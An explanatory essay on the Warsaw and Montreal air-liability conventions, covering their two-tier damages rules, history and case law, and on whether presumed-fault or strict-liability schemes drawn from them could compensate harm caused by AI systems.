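# Airline liability treaties as a model for compensating harm from AI

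## What do the treaties make an airline pay?

The Warsaw Convention of 1929 and the Montreal Convention of 1999 set what an airline owes when a passenger on an international flight dies or is injured. They also cover delay, baggage and cargo. Montreal came into force in November 2003 and has replaced Warsaw for most international travel. By October 2026, 144 states and the European Union had joined it. Warsaw still applies to journeys that Montreal doesn't cover, usually because one of the countries involved never joined the newer treaty. A few writers on AI policy have proposed similar rules for harm from AI systems.

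Liability here means a legal duty to pay for someone else's loss, and the money is called damages. In most countries, the ordinary rule for injuries is based on fault, so the victim must prove that the other side was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Under strict liability, the defendant pays whether or not it was careless. Presumed fault means that the law treats the defendant as careless unless it proves otherwise. Either rule can come with a cap, which limits how much a liable party must pay. Warsaw combined presumed fault with a low cap. Montreal applies strict liability to the first part of each passenger's loss and presumed fault to the rest, with no cap for death or injury.

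### Which flights and which injuries count

Suppose a passenger flying from London to New York dies when the aircraft crashes on landing, and the family claims against the carrier, the treaty's word for the airline that sold or operated the flight. Under Article 1, the Montreal Convention applies if the places of departure and destination are in two member states, or in one member state with an agreed stop in another country. The treaty text, as printed in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air* (2004), bases this test on "the agreement between the parties", which in practice means the ticket, so two people in the same row can fall under different treaties.

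Article 17 makes the carrier liable for death or bodily injury provided only that the cause was an accident that took place on board or while the passenger was boarding or leaving. The treaty does not define "accident". The usual definition comes from *Air France v. Saks* (1985), a U.S. Supreme Court case under Warsaw. Valerie Saks felt severe pain in her left ear as her flight from Paris descended to Los Angeles in November 1980, and five days later a doctor concluded that she had gone permanently deaf in it. All the available evidence indicated that the cabin pressure system had worked normally. The court found for the airline, holding that an accident is "an unexpected or unusual event or happening that is external to the passenger" and that a passenger's internal reaction to the normal operation of the aircraft does not qualify. It based much of its reasoning on Warsaw's wording, which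 made airlines liable for an "accident" to passengers but for an "occurrence" affecting baggage. The court inferred that the drafters meant different things by the two words.

The definition is still generous. Only one link in the chain of causes has to be unusual, and the court cited with approval earlier decisions that had counted a hijacking, terrorist attacks and a drunken passenger who fell on another. Canadian courts use the same test, according to Lexology's *Aviation Liability* (2026), a guide for practitioners. The test depends on the kind of event, not on how careful the airline was, so a passenger can meet it even if the airline did everything right.

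Courts have had more trouble with the phrase "bodily injury." In May 1983 an Eastern Airlines jet out of Miami lost its three engines one after another. The crew told the passengers that the plane would ditch in the Atlantic, but then restarted an engine and landed safely. A group of passengers sued for mental distress alone and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Eastern Airlines, Inc. v. Floyd et al* (1991). The authentic text of the Warsaw Convention is in French, and the justices found no French statute, judgment or treatise from before the treaty that applied its phrase, *lésion corporelle*, to purely mental harm. They added that the drafters had cared more about limiting a new industry's liability than about full recovery for passengers.

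According to Harding's *Psychological injury and the Montreal Convention* (2022), the highest courts of Canada, Australia and South Africa reached the same result under Warsaw, while Israel's Supreme Court had reached the opposite one in 1984. Courts generally allow compensation for mental illness caused by a physical injury. The sharpest break came under Montreal, in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *BT contre Laudamotion GmbH* (2022). An engine exploded as a flight from London to Vienna was taking off, and during the evacuation a blast threw one passenger several metres through the air. She had no physical injury but developed post-traumatic stress disorder. The court held that the airline must compensate such an injury like a bodily one if the passenger proves that it is serious enough to affect her general health and require medical treatment.

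Harding calls the reasoning perfunctory and doubts that the conditions will exclude many claims, since almost any diagnosable psychiatric illness would seem to meet them. The first criticism seems fair when applied to the court's reading of the word "bodily". But the court could cite the treaty's preamble, which refers to consumer protection and equitable compensation, and the fact that a psychological injury can be worse than a broken arm. Neither argument has settled the matter internationally, so the same claim can succeed in Vienna and fail in Toronto.

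### The two tiers

Once the family has shown an accident and a death or bodily injury, Article 21 divides the loss into tiers. The carrier owes the first tier, up to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (SDR), even if it proves that it took good care. The SDR is a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, valued the threshold at about $202,500 when announcing it in October 2024. The latest five-yearly inflation review had raised it from 128,821 SDR, with effect from 28 December 2024. The original treaty set it at 100,000 SDR.

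The second tier is any amount above that threshold. The carrier owes this too, unless it proves either that the damage was not due to negligence or another wrongful act by the carrier, its servants or its agents, or that someone else was solely to blame.

A family recovers only the loss it proves. If that loss is 60,000 SDR (about $80,000 at the October 2024 rate), it receives 60,000, not the threshold amount of 151,880. If the loss is 1,000,000 SDR, the carrier owes the first 151,880 even if it was not at fault. It also owes the remaining 848,120 (about $1.13 million) unless it makes one of the two proofs.

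Article 20 reduces either sum if the carrier proves that the passenger's own negligence contributed to the damage. The reduction is proportional to the passenger's share of the blame and applies in both tiers. If the passenger in the smaller claim was a quarter to blame, the family would receive 45,000.

Montreal sets no limit on liability for death or injury, though people often describe the 151,880 SDR as the limit on a death claim. The European Commission (2008) described the treaty as "a regime of unlimited liability" for death and injury. The treaty does cap liability for delay, baggage and cargo.

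| Loss | Basis of liability | Most the carrier owes |
|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury, up to 151,880 SDR | Strict | The proven loss |
| Death or bodily injury, above 151,880 SDR | Presumed fault | The proven loss, without a cap |
| Delay of a passenger | Presumed fault: no liability if the carrier took all reasonable measures | 6,303 SDR |
| Checked baggage | Strict, except for defects in the baggage itself | 1,519 SDR per passenger |
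| Cargo | Strict, with exceptions such as war and defective packing | 26 SDR per kilogram |

A passenger or shipper can get a higher cap by declaring a higher value in advance and paying a supplement. The caps on delay and baggage do not apply if the claimant proves that the carrier caused the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage would probably result, but the cargo cap applies even in those cases.

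A large death claim therefore depends almost entirely on whether the carrier can clear itself of fault. A 2009 conference paper, DCCD Doc No. 25, argues that this is nearly impossible after a major crash. It should at least be hard, because the carrier has to prove a negative, so any gap in the evidence about what went wrong counts against it.

*N.S. v. Ukraine International Airlines PJSC*, decided by the Court of Appeal for Ontario in 2025, looks at first like a very favourable case for an airline. On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard fired two missiles at flight PS752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. The aircraft had kept to its approved flight path. But Iran had launched ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq about four hours before take-off, and the US aviation regulator had since barred American aircraft from Iranian airspace, citing the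 risk of misidentification. One manager at the airline assessed the security risk alone, apparently because he did not want to disturb colleagues on the morning after Orthodox Christmas. He judged the risk to be higher than it had been two days earlier, but acceptable.

The trial judge found that he had missed necessary and available information, had not made sure anyone did the separate safety assessment that industry standards required, and had not spoken to the flight's commander. The airline had therefore failed to prove that it was not negligent, and it also failed to prove that the missile crew alone was to blame. The Court of Appeal for Ontario upheld the result in August 2025, leaving the airline with unlimited liability for the claims under Montreal. The ruling does not affect other families' claims from the same flight, which fall under Warsaw.

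This is good evidence that another party's crime will not by itself clear the carrier, but weaker evidence that escaping liability is "nearly impossible". The judge based her decision on particular failures by the airline, not merely on a lack of proof. An airline that had done its assessments properly could have argued a different case.

On 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of flydubai flight FZ 1073 from Dubai to Tel Aviv tried and failed to crash the plane. Globes' *flydubai passengers could receive $210,000 each* (2026) quotes Israeli aviation lawyers on compensation. One of them, Shay Ben-Haim, called the 151,880 SDR a "ceiling" but acknowledged that an airline may owe more. Another, Boaz Regev, said that claimants would need to prove the company's guilt, but Article 21 puts the burden of proof on the airline. On the facts so far reported, the second tier seems open to any passenger with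 a large enough loss, because a co-pilot is the carrier's own servant. Article 21 does not require the servant to have been acting within the scope of the job, although other articles of the treaty do.

According to Regev, Israel's Supreme Court has not decided whether passengers whose only injury is psychological trauma can claim under the Montreal Convention, although Israeli precedent from the 1976 Entebbe hijacking allowed such claims under the Warsaw Convention.

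### Bringing the claim

A bereaved family may need money long before any judgment. Article 28 requires the carrier to make advance payments for immediate needs, but only if its national law requires them, which Canadian law, for example, does not. An advance is not an admission of liability, and the carrier may deduct it from what it later pays.

Under Article 33, the family can sue in the carrier's domicile, at its principal place of business, where it has the office through which it made the contract, or at the destination. For death and injury, the family can also sue in the country where the passenger had a principal and permanent residence, if the carrier operates passenger services to or from that country and does business there from its own premises or a partner airline's. The choice can make a large difference to the payout because courts treat mental injury so differently. If one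 airline sold the ticket and another flew the plane, the family may sue either or both.

Article 35 extinguishes the right to damages unless the claimant sues within two years of the date the aircraft arrived or should have arrived. According to Lexology, Canadian courts treat this deadline as absolute. In one British Columbia case, a plaintiff sued without relying on the Convention, and the court refused to let the plaintiff add a claim under it after the two years had passed.

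A carrier that has paid may not be the party most to blame, and Article 37 leaves it free to seek recourse, which means recovering the money from others who contributed, such as the maker of a faulty engine. Lawyers call it channelling when a rule directs victims' claims to one party, whoever else contributed to the harm. Montreal does this only in part. It gives passengers a defendant who must pay the first tier even if it was not at fault, but it does not bar claims against others, and some of the PS752 families sued Iran and the Revolutionary Guard as well as the airline. The treaty gives no claim to third parties, meaning victims who had no contract with whoever caused the harm, such as people on the ground under a crash.

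### No other route to damages

Article 29 limits passengers' rights in exchange for these advantages. It subjects any action for damages in the carriage of passengers, "however founded", to the treaty's conditions and limits. The Supreme Court of Canada calls this principle exclusivity in *International Air Transport Association v Canada Transportation Agency* (2024). A passenger who cannot meet the requirements of Article 17 cannot sue for ordinary negligence instead. Warsaw had a similar provision, and the U.S. Supreme Court's *El Al Israel Airlines, Ltd. v. Tsui Yuan Tseng* (1999) shows how it works. Tseng sued over a search that had caused her no bodily injury. The trial court held that she could not recover under the treaty or under New York tort law.

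The treaties can produce harsh results. Harding describes a British case, *Stott v Thomas Cook*, in which a passenger who had suffered flagrant discrimination recovered nothing. The judges thought this unfair but said that only the member states could change the treaty.

Article 29 also rules out punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Even an airline whose conduct was outrageous owes only what the passenger lost. Article 26 voids any contract term that reduces the airline's liability below what the treaty requires, though the airline may agree to pay more.

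### The duty to insure

Unlimited liability is worth little if the airline is insolvent. Warsaw did not make insurance compulsory, but Article 50 of Montreal requires member states to make their carriers hold "adequate insurance", without naming a sum. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 785/2004* (2004) sets a minimum of 250,000 SDR per passenger on commercial flights within, into or out of the Union. The policy must cover war, terrorism and hijacking, and an EU member state that doubts a carrier's cover must keep the aircraft on the ground until it sees evidence.

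That minimum covers the whole first tier and 98,120 SDR of the second. In the claim for 1,000,000 SDR, a carrier that had bought only the minimum and could not prove it was not at fault would have to pay the remaining 750,000 SDR from its own funds.

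## Why was the 1929 cap abandoned?

Under the original Warsaw Convention, the family with the claim for 1,000,000 SDR would have received at most about 8,300 SDR, less than 1 per cent of its loss, unless it could prove wilful misconduct by the airline. Governments tried for forty years to agree on a better figure, but in the end the airlines gave up the cap themselves.

### The bargain of 1929

In the 1920s, a passenger hurt on a flight between two countries could not easily tell which law governed the claim. *The regime for international air carrier liability* (Grigorieff, 2021) lists candidates including the law of the passenger's nationality, the carrier's home, the place where the parties made the contract, and the country of departure or arrival. The choice could decide the case, because the United Kingdom let an airline exclude all liability by contract and France did not. Flying was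 also dangerous. Grigorieff gives a rate of 28 fatal accidents per hundred million passenger-kilometres for 1925 to 1929, against 0.02 in 1999.

France called a conference on the problem in 1925, and delegates from 33 countries settled the treaty at Warsaw in October 1929. They took the idea of limited liability from maritime law. According to *The Modernisation of Air Carrier Liability* (Sipos, 2019), the main purpose was to protect airlines from a crash that could bankrupt them. A limit also made insurance cheaper, since an insurer could calculate the maximum passenger claims by multiplying the cap by the number of seats.

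The airline had to pay for death or injury in an accident unless it proved that it and its agents had taken "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, or that they could not have taken them. In return, it owed no more than 125,000 gold francs per passenger. The cap did not apply if the airline's wilful misconduct had caused the damage, and the airline could not set a lower cap in the ticket. *Mismanagement and Misinterpretation* (Bechky 1994) calls this exchange the treaty's "essential bargain", following two former State Department lawyers, Andreas Lowenfeld and Allan Mendelsohn.

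Cordell Hull, the secretary of state when the United States joined the convention in 1934, argued that both sides would gain. He said passengers would have a more definite basis for recovery, there would be fewer lawsuits, and fares would fall. Lowenfeld and Mendelsohn thought the cap "low even in 1929". The airlines clearly gained more from the exchange, but passengers now had a claim even where their tickets would previously have excluded all liability.

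### What 125,000 francs was worth

Writers usually put the cap at about $8,300, but some put it at $12,000. The difference comes from the unit. The treaty's franc was a quantity of gold, not a coin, and a U.S. Department of Justice brief gives it as 65.5 milligrams, nine-tenths pure. The cap of 125,000 francs therefore equaled about 237 troy ounces of pure gold, worth about $4,900 in 1929 at the official American price of $20.67 an ounce. The United States raised the price to $35 in January 1934, a few months before it joined the treaty, which made the same gold worth $8,291.87.

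The $12,000 figure appears in ICAO's *International Air Law Treaty Workshop* (2026), training slides that convert the limits from SDR to dollars at a more recent exchange rate. The cap is about 8,300 in both SDR and 1934 dollars because the SDR had the same gold value as the dollar when it began in 1969. The SDR has since risen against the dollar.

The cap was set in gold, but inflation still eroded it because the official gold price stayed at $35 an ounce until the early 1970s. After the United States abolished the official price, claimants asked courts to use the much higher market price. The U.S. Supreme Court refused in *Trans World Airlines v. Franklin Mint* (1984), a case about lost cargo, and kept the old dollar figure.

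### Repairs that did not hold

| Year | Instrument | Limit for death or injury | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Warsaw Convention | 125,000 francs (about $8,300 from 1934) | In force 1933 |
| 1955 | Hague Protocol | 250,000 francs (about $16,600) | In force 1963 |
| 1966 | Carriers' agreement | $75,000 | Journeys to, from or through the United States only |
| 1971 | Guatemala City Protocol | 1,500,000 francs (about $100,000) | Never in force |
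| 1975 | Additional Protocol No. 3 | 100,000 SDR | Never in force |
| 1995 | Airlines' waiver | None | Binding only on airlines that signed |
| 1999 | Montreal Convention | None | In force 2003 |

The Hague Protocol doubled the cap, but American consumer prices had also doubled between 1934 and 1955, so the protocol did little more than restore the value the cap had when the United States joined. It took eight years to come into force. The United States signed it, but the Senate still had not consented to it when Bechky was writing in 1994. The protocol also split the system, because the limit depended on which instruments the countries at each end of the journey had accepted. ICAO's *Contracting Parties to the Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules* lists 152 parties to the Warsaw Convention and 137 to the protocol.

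American opinion had turned against the cap by the 1960s. In 1962, a chartered Air France jet carrying 122 members of the Atlanta Art Association crashed on takeoff from Paris. When relatives sued over 62 of the deaths, the airline argued that it owed at most $8,291.87 for each. In *Block v. Compagnie Nationale Air France* (1967), the Fifth Circuit held that the Warsaw Convention governed the flight.

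Meanwhile, the bargain had lost much of its value to passengers. American courts had begun to make wide use of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that allows a jury to infer negligence from the accident. Passengers who could rely on it had little need for the treaty's presumption of fault, but they still had to accept the cap.

The United States asked other governments for a limit of $100,000, or $75,000 for the time being. Many thought this excessive. Inflation alone would not have justified it, since the cap's 1934 value was only about $20,000 in 1965 prices. The rest of the gap seems to exist because the cap was too low from the start and because it was hard to choose one sum for countries with very different incomes and court awards.

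On 15 November 1965, the United States gave the six months' notice required to leave the Warsaw Convention. It withdrew the notice on 13 May 1966, two days before the deadline, because the airlines serving the country had agreed to pay up to $75,000 per passenger. They also gave up the defence that they had taken "all necessary measures" to avoid the damage, so they would be liable up to that amount even if they were not at fault. The agreement was legally a contract rather than a treaty, and it relied on a clause in the convention that let a carrier and a passenger agree on a higher limit.

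The compromise kept the United States in the system but made the caps less uniform. It covered only journeys that started, ended or had a planned stop in the United States, so an American flying between two foreign countries still came under one of the lower caps. It also didn't adjust for inflation, so by 1995 the $75,000 cap was worth only about $16,000 in 1966 dollars.

Governments tried again in 1971 with the Guatemala City Protocol. It would have raised the cap to about $100,000 and made the airline strictly liable up to that amount, but the cap would have had no exceptions, even for wilful misconduct. Additional Protocol No. 3, signed in 1975, restated the limit as 100,000 SDR. The US Senate voted 50 to 42 in favour of the 1975 package in 1983, well short of the two-thirds a treaty needs. Cheng (2004), in *A New Era in the Law of International Carriage by Air*, argues that other countries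 wait for the United States before joining such treaties, and that the 1971 and 1975 protocols lost credibility because it did not join.

### Lawsuits to break the cap

Warsaw's drafters had hoped for fewer lawsuits, but American claimants worked hard to escape the limit, often before sympathetic judges, as *Carriage by Air in the U.S. Court of Appeals* describes. Some argued that the ticket had not properly warned passengers that the airline's liability was limited, as it was required to do. In *Lisi v. Alitalia* (1966), the airline lost the protection of the cap because it had printed the warning in type too small to read. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 in 1983, relatives of the people killed complained that the warning was in 8-point type, when the 1966 agreement required 10-point. The US Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1989.

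The other way to escape the cap was to prove wilful misconduct by the airline. After a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988, victims' families sued Pan Am, and in July 1992 a jury found it had committed wilful misconduct. The first award was $9.23 million, more than 120 times the $75,000 cap. In 1994 an appeal court upheld the finding of liability but sent the calculation of damages back to the trial court. Trials on damages for 207 passengers were still to come. By then Pan Am was bankrupt, and the Korean Air Lines litigation was in its eleventh year.

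Bechky blames much of this on American judges, who he thinks misread the treaty and managed the cases badly. He thinks that a presumption of fault combined with a low cap should encourage settlement. That may hold where a passenger's loss is close to the cap. But a family that has lost millions gives up very little by refusing $75,000 and trying to prove wilful misconduct, and it gives up even less as inflation erodes the cap. Better judges would not have removed that incentive. Some Lockerbie families, as Bechky acknowledges, also wanted a public finding that Pan Am was responsible, which no settlement formula could have given them.

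### The airlines waive the limit

By this time, the insurance argument for the cap had weakened. Cheng quotes John Brennan, president of United States Aviation Underwriters, who told a seminar in 1981 that unlimited liability would bring "the smallest, if any, increase in the premiums". Another underwriter at the seminar agreed.

Some countries and airlines acted without waiting for a new treaty. An Italian law of 1988 required airlines to accept a limit of 100,000 SDR, and Japan's airlines waived the cap in 1992. In 1995, members of the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, agreed to waive it too. Under an implementing agreement of 1996, they also gave up the defence of "all necessary measures" for the first 100,000 SDR of each claim. The two tiers of the Montreal Convention began as this contract among airlines, which 116 carriers had signed by 2020,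 according to Grigorieff.

But a contract binds only those who sign it, and the patchwork of treaties remained in force. The Montreal Convention of May 1999 put the same arrangement into a single treaty. The United States became the thirtieth country to ratify it, which brought it into force in 2003. It has 145 parties, most recently Turkmenistan (March 2026) and Grenada (June 2026), according to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026).

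Montreal also dealt with inflation. Under Article 24, ICAO reviews the treaty's limits every five years and changes them only if prices have risen by more than 10 per cent since the last revision. No parliament has to vote on the change, which takes effect unless a majority of the member states register their disapproval (IATA, 2024). The threshold between the tiers rose from 100,000 SDR to 113,100 in 2009, stayed there after the 2014 review, and rose to 128,821 in 2019. In 2024 ICAO raised it to the present 151,880, applying an inflation factor of 17.9 per cent (Augusta Abogados, *Revision of the limits of liability under the Montreal Convention 1999*).

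The Montreal threshold has risen by 52 per cent since 2003, while American consumer prices have risen by about 70 per cent. The treaty's index averages inflation across the countries whose currencies make up the SDR, including Japan, where inflation has been very low. A lag like this directly reduced the compensation bereaved families received under Warsaw, but under Montreal it only changes the amount above which an airline may try to prove it was not at fault.

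### Did the cap help the industry grow?

There is little evidence that capping liability helped the young aviation industry grow, though writers on drones and AI have since adopted the idea that a cap helps new industries in this way.

American domestic flying offers a rough comparison, because Warsaw did not apply to passengers on purely domestic journeys, whose claims came under state law. Grigorieff cites National Air and Space Museum figures showing that American airlines carried more than 450,000 passengers in 1934 and 1.2 million in 1938. Most of them must have been domestic travellers, so air travel could evidently grow fast without the treaty's cap. (The museum's figure of only 6,000 for 1930 looks much too low, since government statistics put that year's traffic in the hundreds of thousands.) The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the government also supported domestic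 airlines through airmail contracts, aircraft were improving quickly, and several states had their own caps on damages for wrongful death.

The cap's effect must also have depended on the law it replaced. A French airline, which could not contract out of liability, gained protection. Under Warsaw, a British airline that had excluded all liability in its tickets went from owing nothing to owing up to 125,000 francs, so growth in its traffic after 1933 can hardly count as evidence for the cap.

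Airlines accepted a ninefold increase in the liability limit on American routes in 1966 and gave up the limit in 1995, although their profits were small. Sipos argues that airlines needed protection because their margins were thin, but one of his figures, a profit of $2.56 per passenger on a one-way flight, is for 2012, 17 years after airlines waived the limit. Pan Am collapsed after Lockerbie, and Bechky attributes the collapse at least partly to the disaster and the litigation. Yet the plaintiffs believed that Pan Am's insurance would cover up to $750 million in damages, and the company went bankrupt before the jury reached a verdict.

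The cap may still have helped airlines in the first years, when crashes were common and insurers had little experience of them. A proper test would compare premiums and airline failures before and after 1933, in countries that joined the Warsaw Convention and countries that did not. Even if the cap did help, that would not show that it had to be so low. As Bechky points out, a higher fixed limit also helps an airline to buy insurance. Help for an infant industry should also end when the industry matures, but the convention set no expiry date for the cap and provided no way to revise it without a new treaty.

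## Who proposes similar rules for AI, and what would they copy?

Formal proposals based on the Warsaw or Montreal conventions seem to exist only for AI that flies aircraft. For AI in general, the closest is an informal suggestion, made in an online debate, that the law should presume an AI company at fault as it does an airline. Other schemes for AI use strict liability, caps or compulsory insurance, but take these from nuclear, motor or product law.

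### AI that flies aircraft

Pilotless passenger flight has begun on a small scale. Stovold and Wilson (2026) note in *Autonomous aircraft and the Montreal Convention 1999* that China's aviation regulator certified the first operators of pilotless passenger aircraft in March 2025, for uses such as sightseeing. They expect such flights to spread within countries before they cross borders, which would delay any pressure on the treaty.

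Kazakhstan asked ICAO to prepare sooner for autonomous flight in a working paper for the agency's 2025 assembly, *Harmonization of Aviation Liability Laws in the Era of Autonomous Flight* (2025). It argued that the treaties assume a human pilot and a defined carrier in control of the flight. Without a pilot, the "operator" might be a software provider, the manager of a drone network or an automated system, and "carrier" may no longer identify the company that should pay. Kazakhstan also asked what would count as an "accident" when no human is present, and whether courts could divide liability among several companies.

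The proposal had two phases. ICAO would first write legal guidance for regulators, manufacturers and operators. If states then agreed, it would explore a protocol to the existing treaties or a new convention. Either might create roles such as "autonomous operator" and "software manager" and assign the duty to compensate. Kazakhstan wanted a dedicated study group under ICAO's Legal Committee.

The worry about "accident" looks weak for passengers, because the *Saks* test depends on whether the event was unexpected or unusual, not on whether anyone was in the cockpit. *International aviation law on liability* (Scott and Hartmann, 2024) raises a better version of the problem, which is that in a new industry such as air taxis, it may be hard to say what is unusual. The worry about "carrier" has more force if a passenger books through one company's app and flies on an aircraft that a second company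 operates with a third company's software. Montreal already lets the passenger sue both the company that sold the journey and the one that performed it, but it does not make the software company a carrier.

Delegates discussed the paper in September 2025. According to ICAO's *Report of the Legal Commission* (2025), the secretariat suggested passing it to an existing study group on pilotless aircraft, and most of the delegations that spoke agreed. One delegation thought it was too soon to assume that common liability rules would benefit autonomous flight, because the technology and national laws needed time to mature. No new work item followed. According to ICAO's *Review of the General Work Programme of the Legal Committee* (2026), the legal item the assembly did add concerns airport and navigation charges under Article 15 of the Chicago Convention.

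ICAO's Legal Committee met in October 2026. Of the papers ICAO lists for the meeting, three were about pilotless aircraft, one was about AI governance, and none had "liability" in its title. According to ICAO's press release, which ATC News reprinted as *ICAO prepares international legal framework for transformative changes in civil aviation* (2026), the committee wants more work on how the Chicago Convention and "other existing instruments" apply to aircraft without a pilot on board. Those instruments could include Montreal, but the release does not mention liability.

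### Who pays when no one is flying

ICAO may see no urgency because the Montreal Convention applies largely regardless of technology. Stovold and Wilson point out that it regulates carriers, not the means by which they fly. The passenger claims against the airline whether a person or a program flew the plane, and Article 37 leaves the airline free to seek recourse from the aircraft's maker or the software supplier. Stovold and Wilson expect the difficult litigation to be about software design and how companies share responsibility, which they think may fall outside the treaty.

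They are right about the first tier. The second is less clear. If a human pilot makes a careless mistake, the carrier cannot avoid liability under that tier, because the pilot is its servant. But the law does not treat software as capable of negligence. If an AI pilot made the same mistake, the carrier might be able to show that it had bought a certified system and maintained it properly, and that nobody on its side had been careless. A family with a loss of 1,000,000 SDR would then receive 151,880 SDR from the carrier and have to pursue the software company for the other 848,120 SDR under ordinary national law.

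Much would depend on whether a court treated the supplier as the carrier's agent. Scott and Hartmann note that new business models may require more attention to the definitions of "servants" and "agents", and that AI may make the causal link between the airline and the accident less direct. A short protocol could deal with this by treating a flight system's errors as the carrier's own. That would be a much smaller change than the new convention Kazakhstan has in mind.

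The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (May 2026) also concludes that the present rules will go on working. The commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, expects strict liability to give a minimum level of cover to passengers and, under domestic law, to people on the ground. Some consultees feared that the minimum for passengers would be too low, but they wanted Montreal updated rather than a separate regime for drones. The commission therefore urged the UK government to raise the matter with ICAO. The consultees' concern seems to have been mainly about the amount of cover, though Stovold and Wilson read it as being about how existing liability rules apply to autonomous flight. Some consultees said the problem affected aviation generally.

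The commission was less satisfied with the law on claims against designers and manufacturers, which it thinks needs a general review in light of AI. The family in the example would also have to rely on that law if the carrier showed it was not at fault.

Scott and Hartmann ask whether commercial drones need the kind of protection that early airlines had. They think a young industry may need such protection to develop, but that it must be balanced against the interests of passengers, shippers and the public. The same argument was made for airlines in 1929, but there is little evidence that the liability cap helped them grow. A small aircraft can also do a lot of damage. Scott and Hartmann mention a Chinese lantern, a paper balloon with a flame inside, that caused £6 million of damage in the UK.

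### Schemes for AI in general

In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on liability for AI, and attached a draft. The draft would have made operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable, except for harm caused by *force majeure* (extraordinary events beyond their control). Operators included deployers, as well as developers that kept some control by supplying data and continuing support. The Parliament drew on the EU's motor insurance rules in requiring operators to carry insurance. Operators would owe at most €2 million for death or injury, and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-material harm that led to economic loss.

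For all other AI systems, the draft presumed the operator at fault. It therefore contained both of Montreal's rules, but chose between them by type of system rather than by size of loss, as Montreal does. Someone hurt by a system outside the high-risk list could have faced a dispute over fault however small the loss.

The ceilings were also less generous than they look, because each covered all the victims of a single operation of a system together. If their combined claims exceeded the ceiling, everyone's payment would have been reduced in proportion. For example, if one faulty operation killed ten people and each family lost €1 million, each would have received €200,000. Warsaw's cap was low, but it applied to each passenger separately.

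The Commission did not take up the scheme. The AI Liability Directive it proposed in September 2022 kept liability based on fault but tried to make cases easier to prove, by giving claimants access to evidence and presuming a causal link between a proven breach of duty and what the AI system did. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, Fernandez (2023) instead called for strict liability for general-purpose AI in *FLI Position on adapting Non-Contractual Civil Liability Rules to Artificial Intelligence*. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposed directive because it saw no prospect of agreement.

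The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by defective products, with no cap and no need to prove negligence. The victim must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though a court may presume either if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. In most cases, a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Airlines have no such defence under the first tier of the Montreal Convention.

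*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) bases its proposal on the rules for nuclear power and does not mention the air treaties. Developers of the most capable models would be strictly liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", which are events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Lawmakers might define these by the sum lost, the type of technical failure, or the people and things affected, such as critical infrastructure. Only the developer would be liable, which channels liability more completely than Montreal does. Liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance.

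Warsaw's drafters wanted a cap to keep airlines solvent. Trout argues instead that a company's liability is limited in practice anyway, because it cannot pay more than it has. A cap set well above the developer's likely assets, with insurance to cover it, would therefore give victims more than unlimited liability without insurance. Trout adds that raising the cap far beyond, say, $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful, and would only make them do less. This is a better case for a cap than the one made in 1929. But if the law fixed the cap in dollars and provided no way to revise it, inflation would erode it just as it eroded Warsaw's.

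The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, would also make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes. The bill treats their work as an ultra-hazardous activity, a legal category that traditionally covers activities such as blasting with dynamite.

Even *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026), a study of compensation across borders, leaves out aviation. Its cases are vaccine injuries, financial crises, nuclear power and environmental damage. Aviation may be missing because Tran is concerned with harm to third parties, who have no claim under the Montreal Convention. Tran considers strict liability, channelling and shared compensation funds as possible models for AI, but sees government backing for such funds as more contentious because the public could bear the losses while companies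 kept the profits.

| Scheme | Who pays | Basis of liability | Cap for death or injury | Compulsory insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention | Carrier | Strict for the first tier, presumed fault above it | None | Yes |
| European Parliament draft, 2020 | Operators, including some developers | Strict for high-risk AI, presumed fault for other AI | €2 million per operation of a high-risk system | Yes, for high-risk AI |
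| EU Product Liability Directive | Mainly the manufacturer | Strict, if the product is defective | None | No |
| Trout | Developer only | Strict, for catastrophic events | Well above the developer's likely assets | Yes |

### The broken leg and the plane crash

The suggestion that mentioned airlines came from opponents of strict liability for advanced AI, who thought it unfair to make a company pay however careful it had been. They preferred to presume the company was at fault unless it could prove otherwise, and noted that this rule already applies when people sue airlines over accidents. Their account describes the second tier of liability under the Montreal Convention but omits the first.

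A practising lawyer replied that crashes involve unusually large sums. They tend to kill or seriously injure several people at once, so the claims are large enough to pay for litigating fault in a complex field. Most injuries from AI will be more ordinary. The lawyer imagined an AI system causing someone to break a leg, with medical bills and a few weeks' lost income totalling $50,000 to $100,000. Few people would sue for that sum if they had to litigate the fault of a complex AI system, even with the burden of proof on the company, so AI companies would escape much of the cost of their carelessness.

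An invented example shows how large the difference is. Suppose that the company produces evidence that it took good care, and the victim needs $60,000 of expert help to answer it. With an even chance of winning $75,000, the victim would recover $37,500 on average, which is less than the experts cost, so suing makes no sense. If a crash kills 100 people and each family has lost $1 million, the families could together spend $2 million on experts, and that would be only 2 per cent of their total claim.

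A first tier of liability that doesn't require fault removes this problem. Montreal's present threshold is worth roughly $200,000, so the entire broken-leg claim would fall below it, and it wouldn't matter how careful the company had been. The two sides could still argue about whether the AI system caused the injury, which will often be harder to establish than the cause of death in a plane crash. Very small losses would also remain a problem. If 10,000 people lose $1,000 each, none will sue alone, so they need a way to claim as a group.

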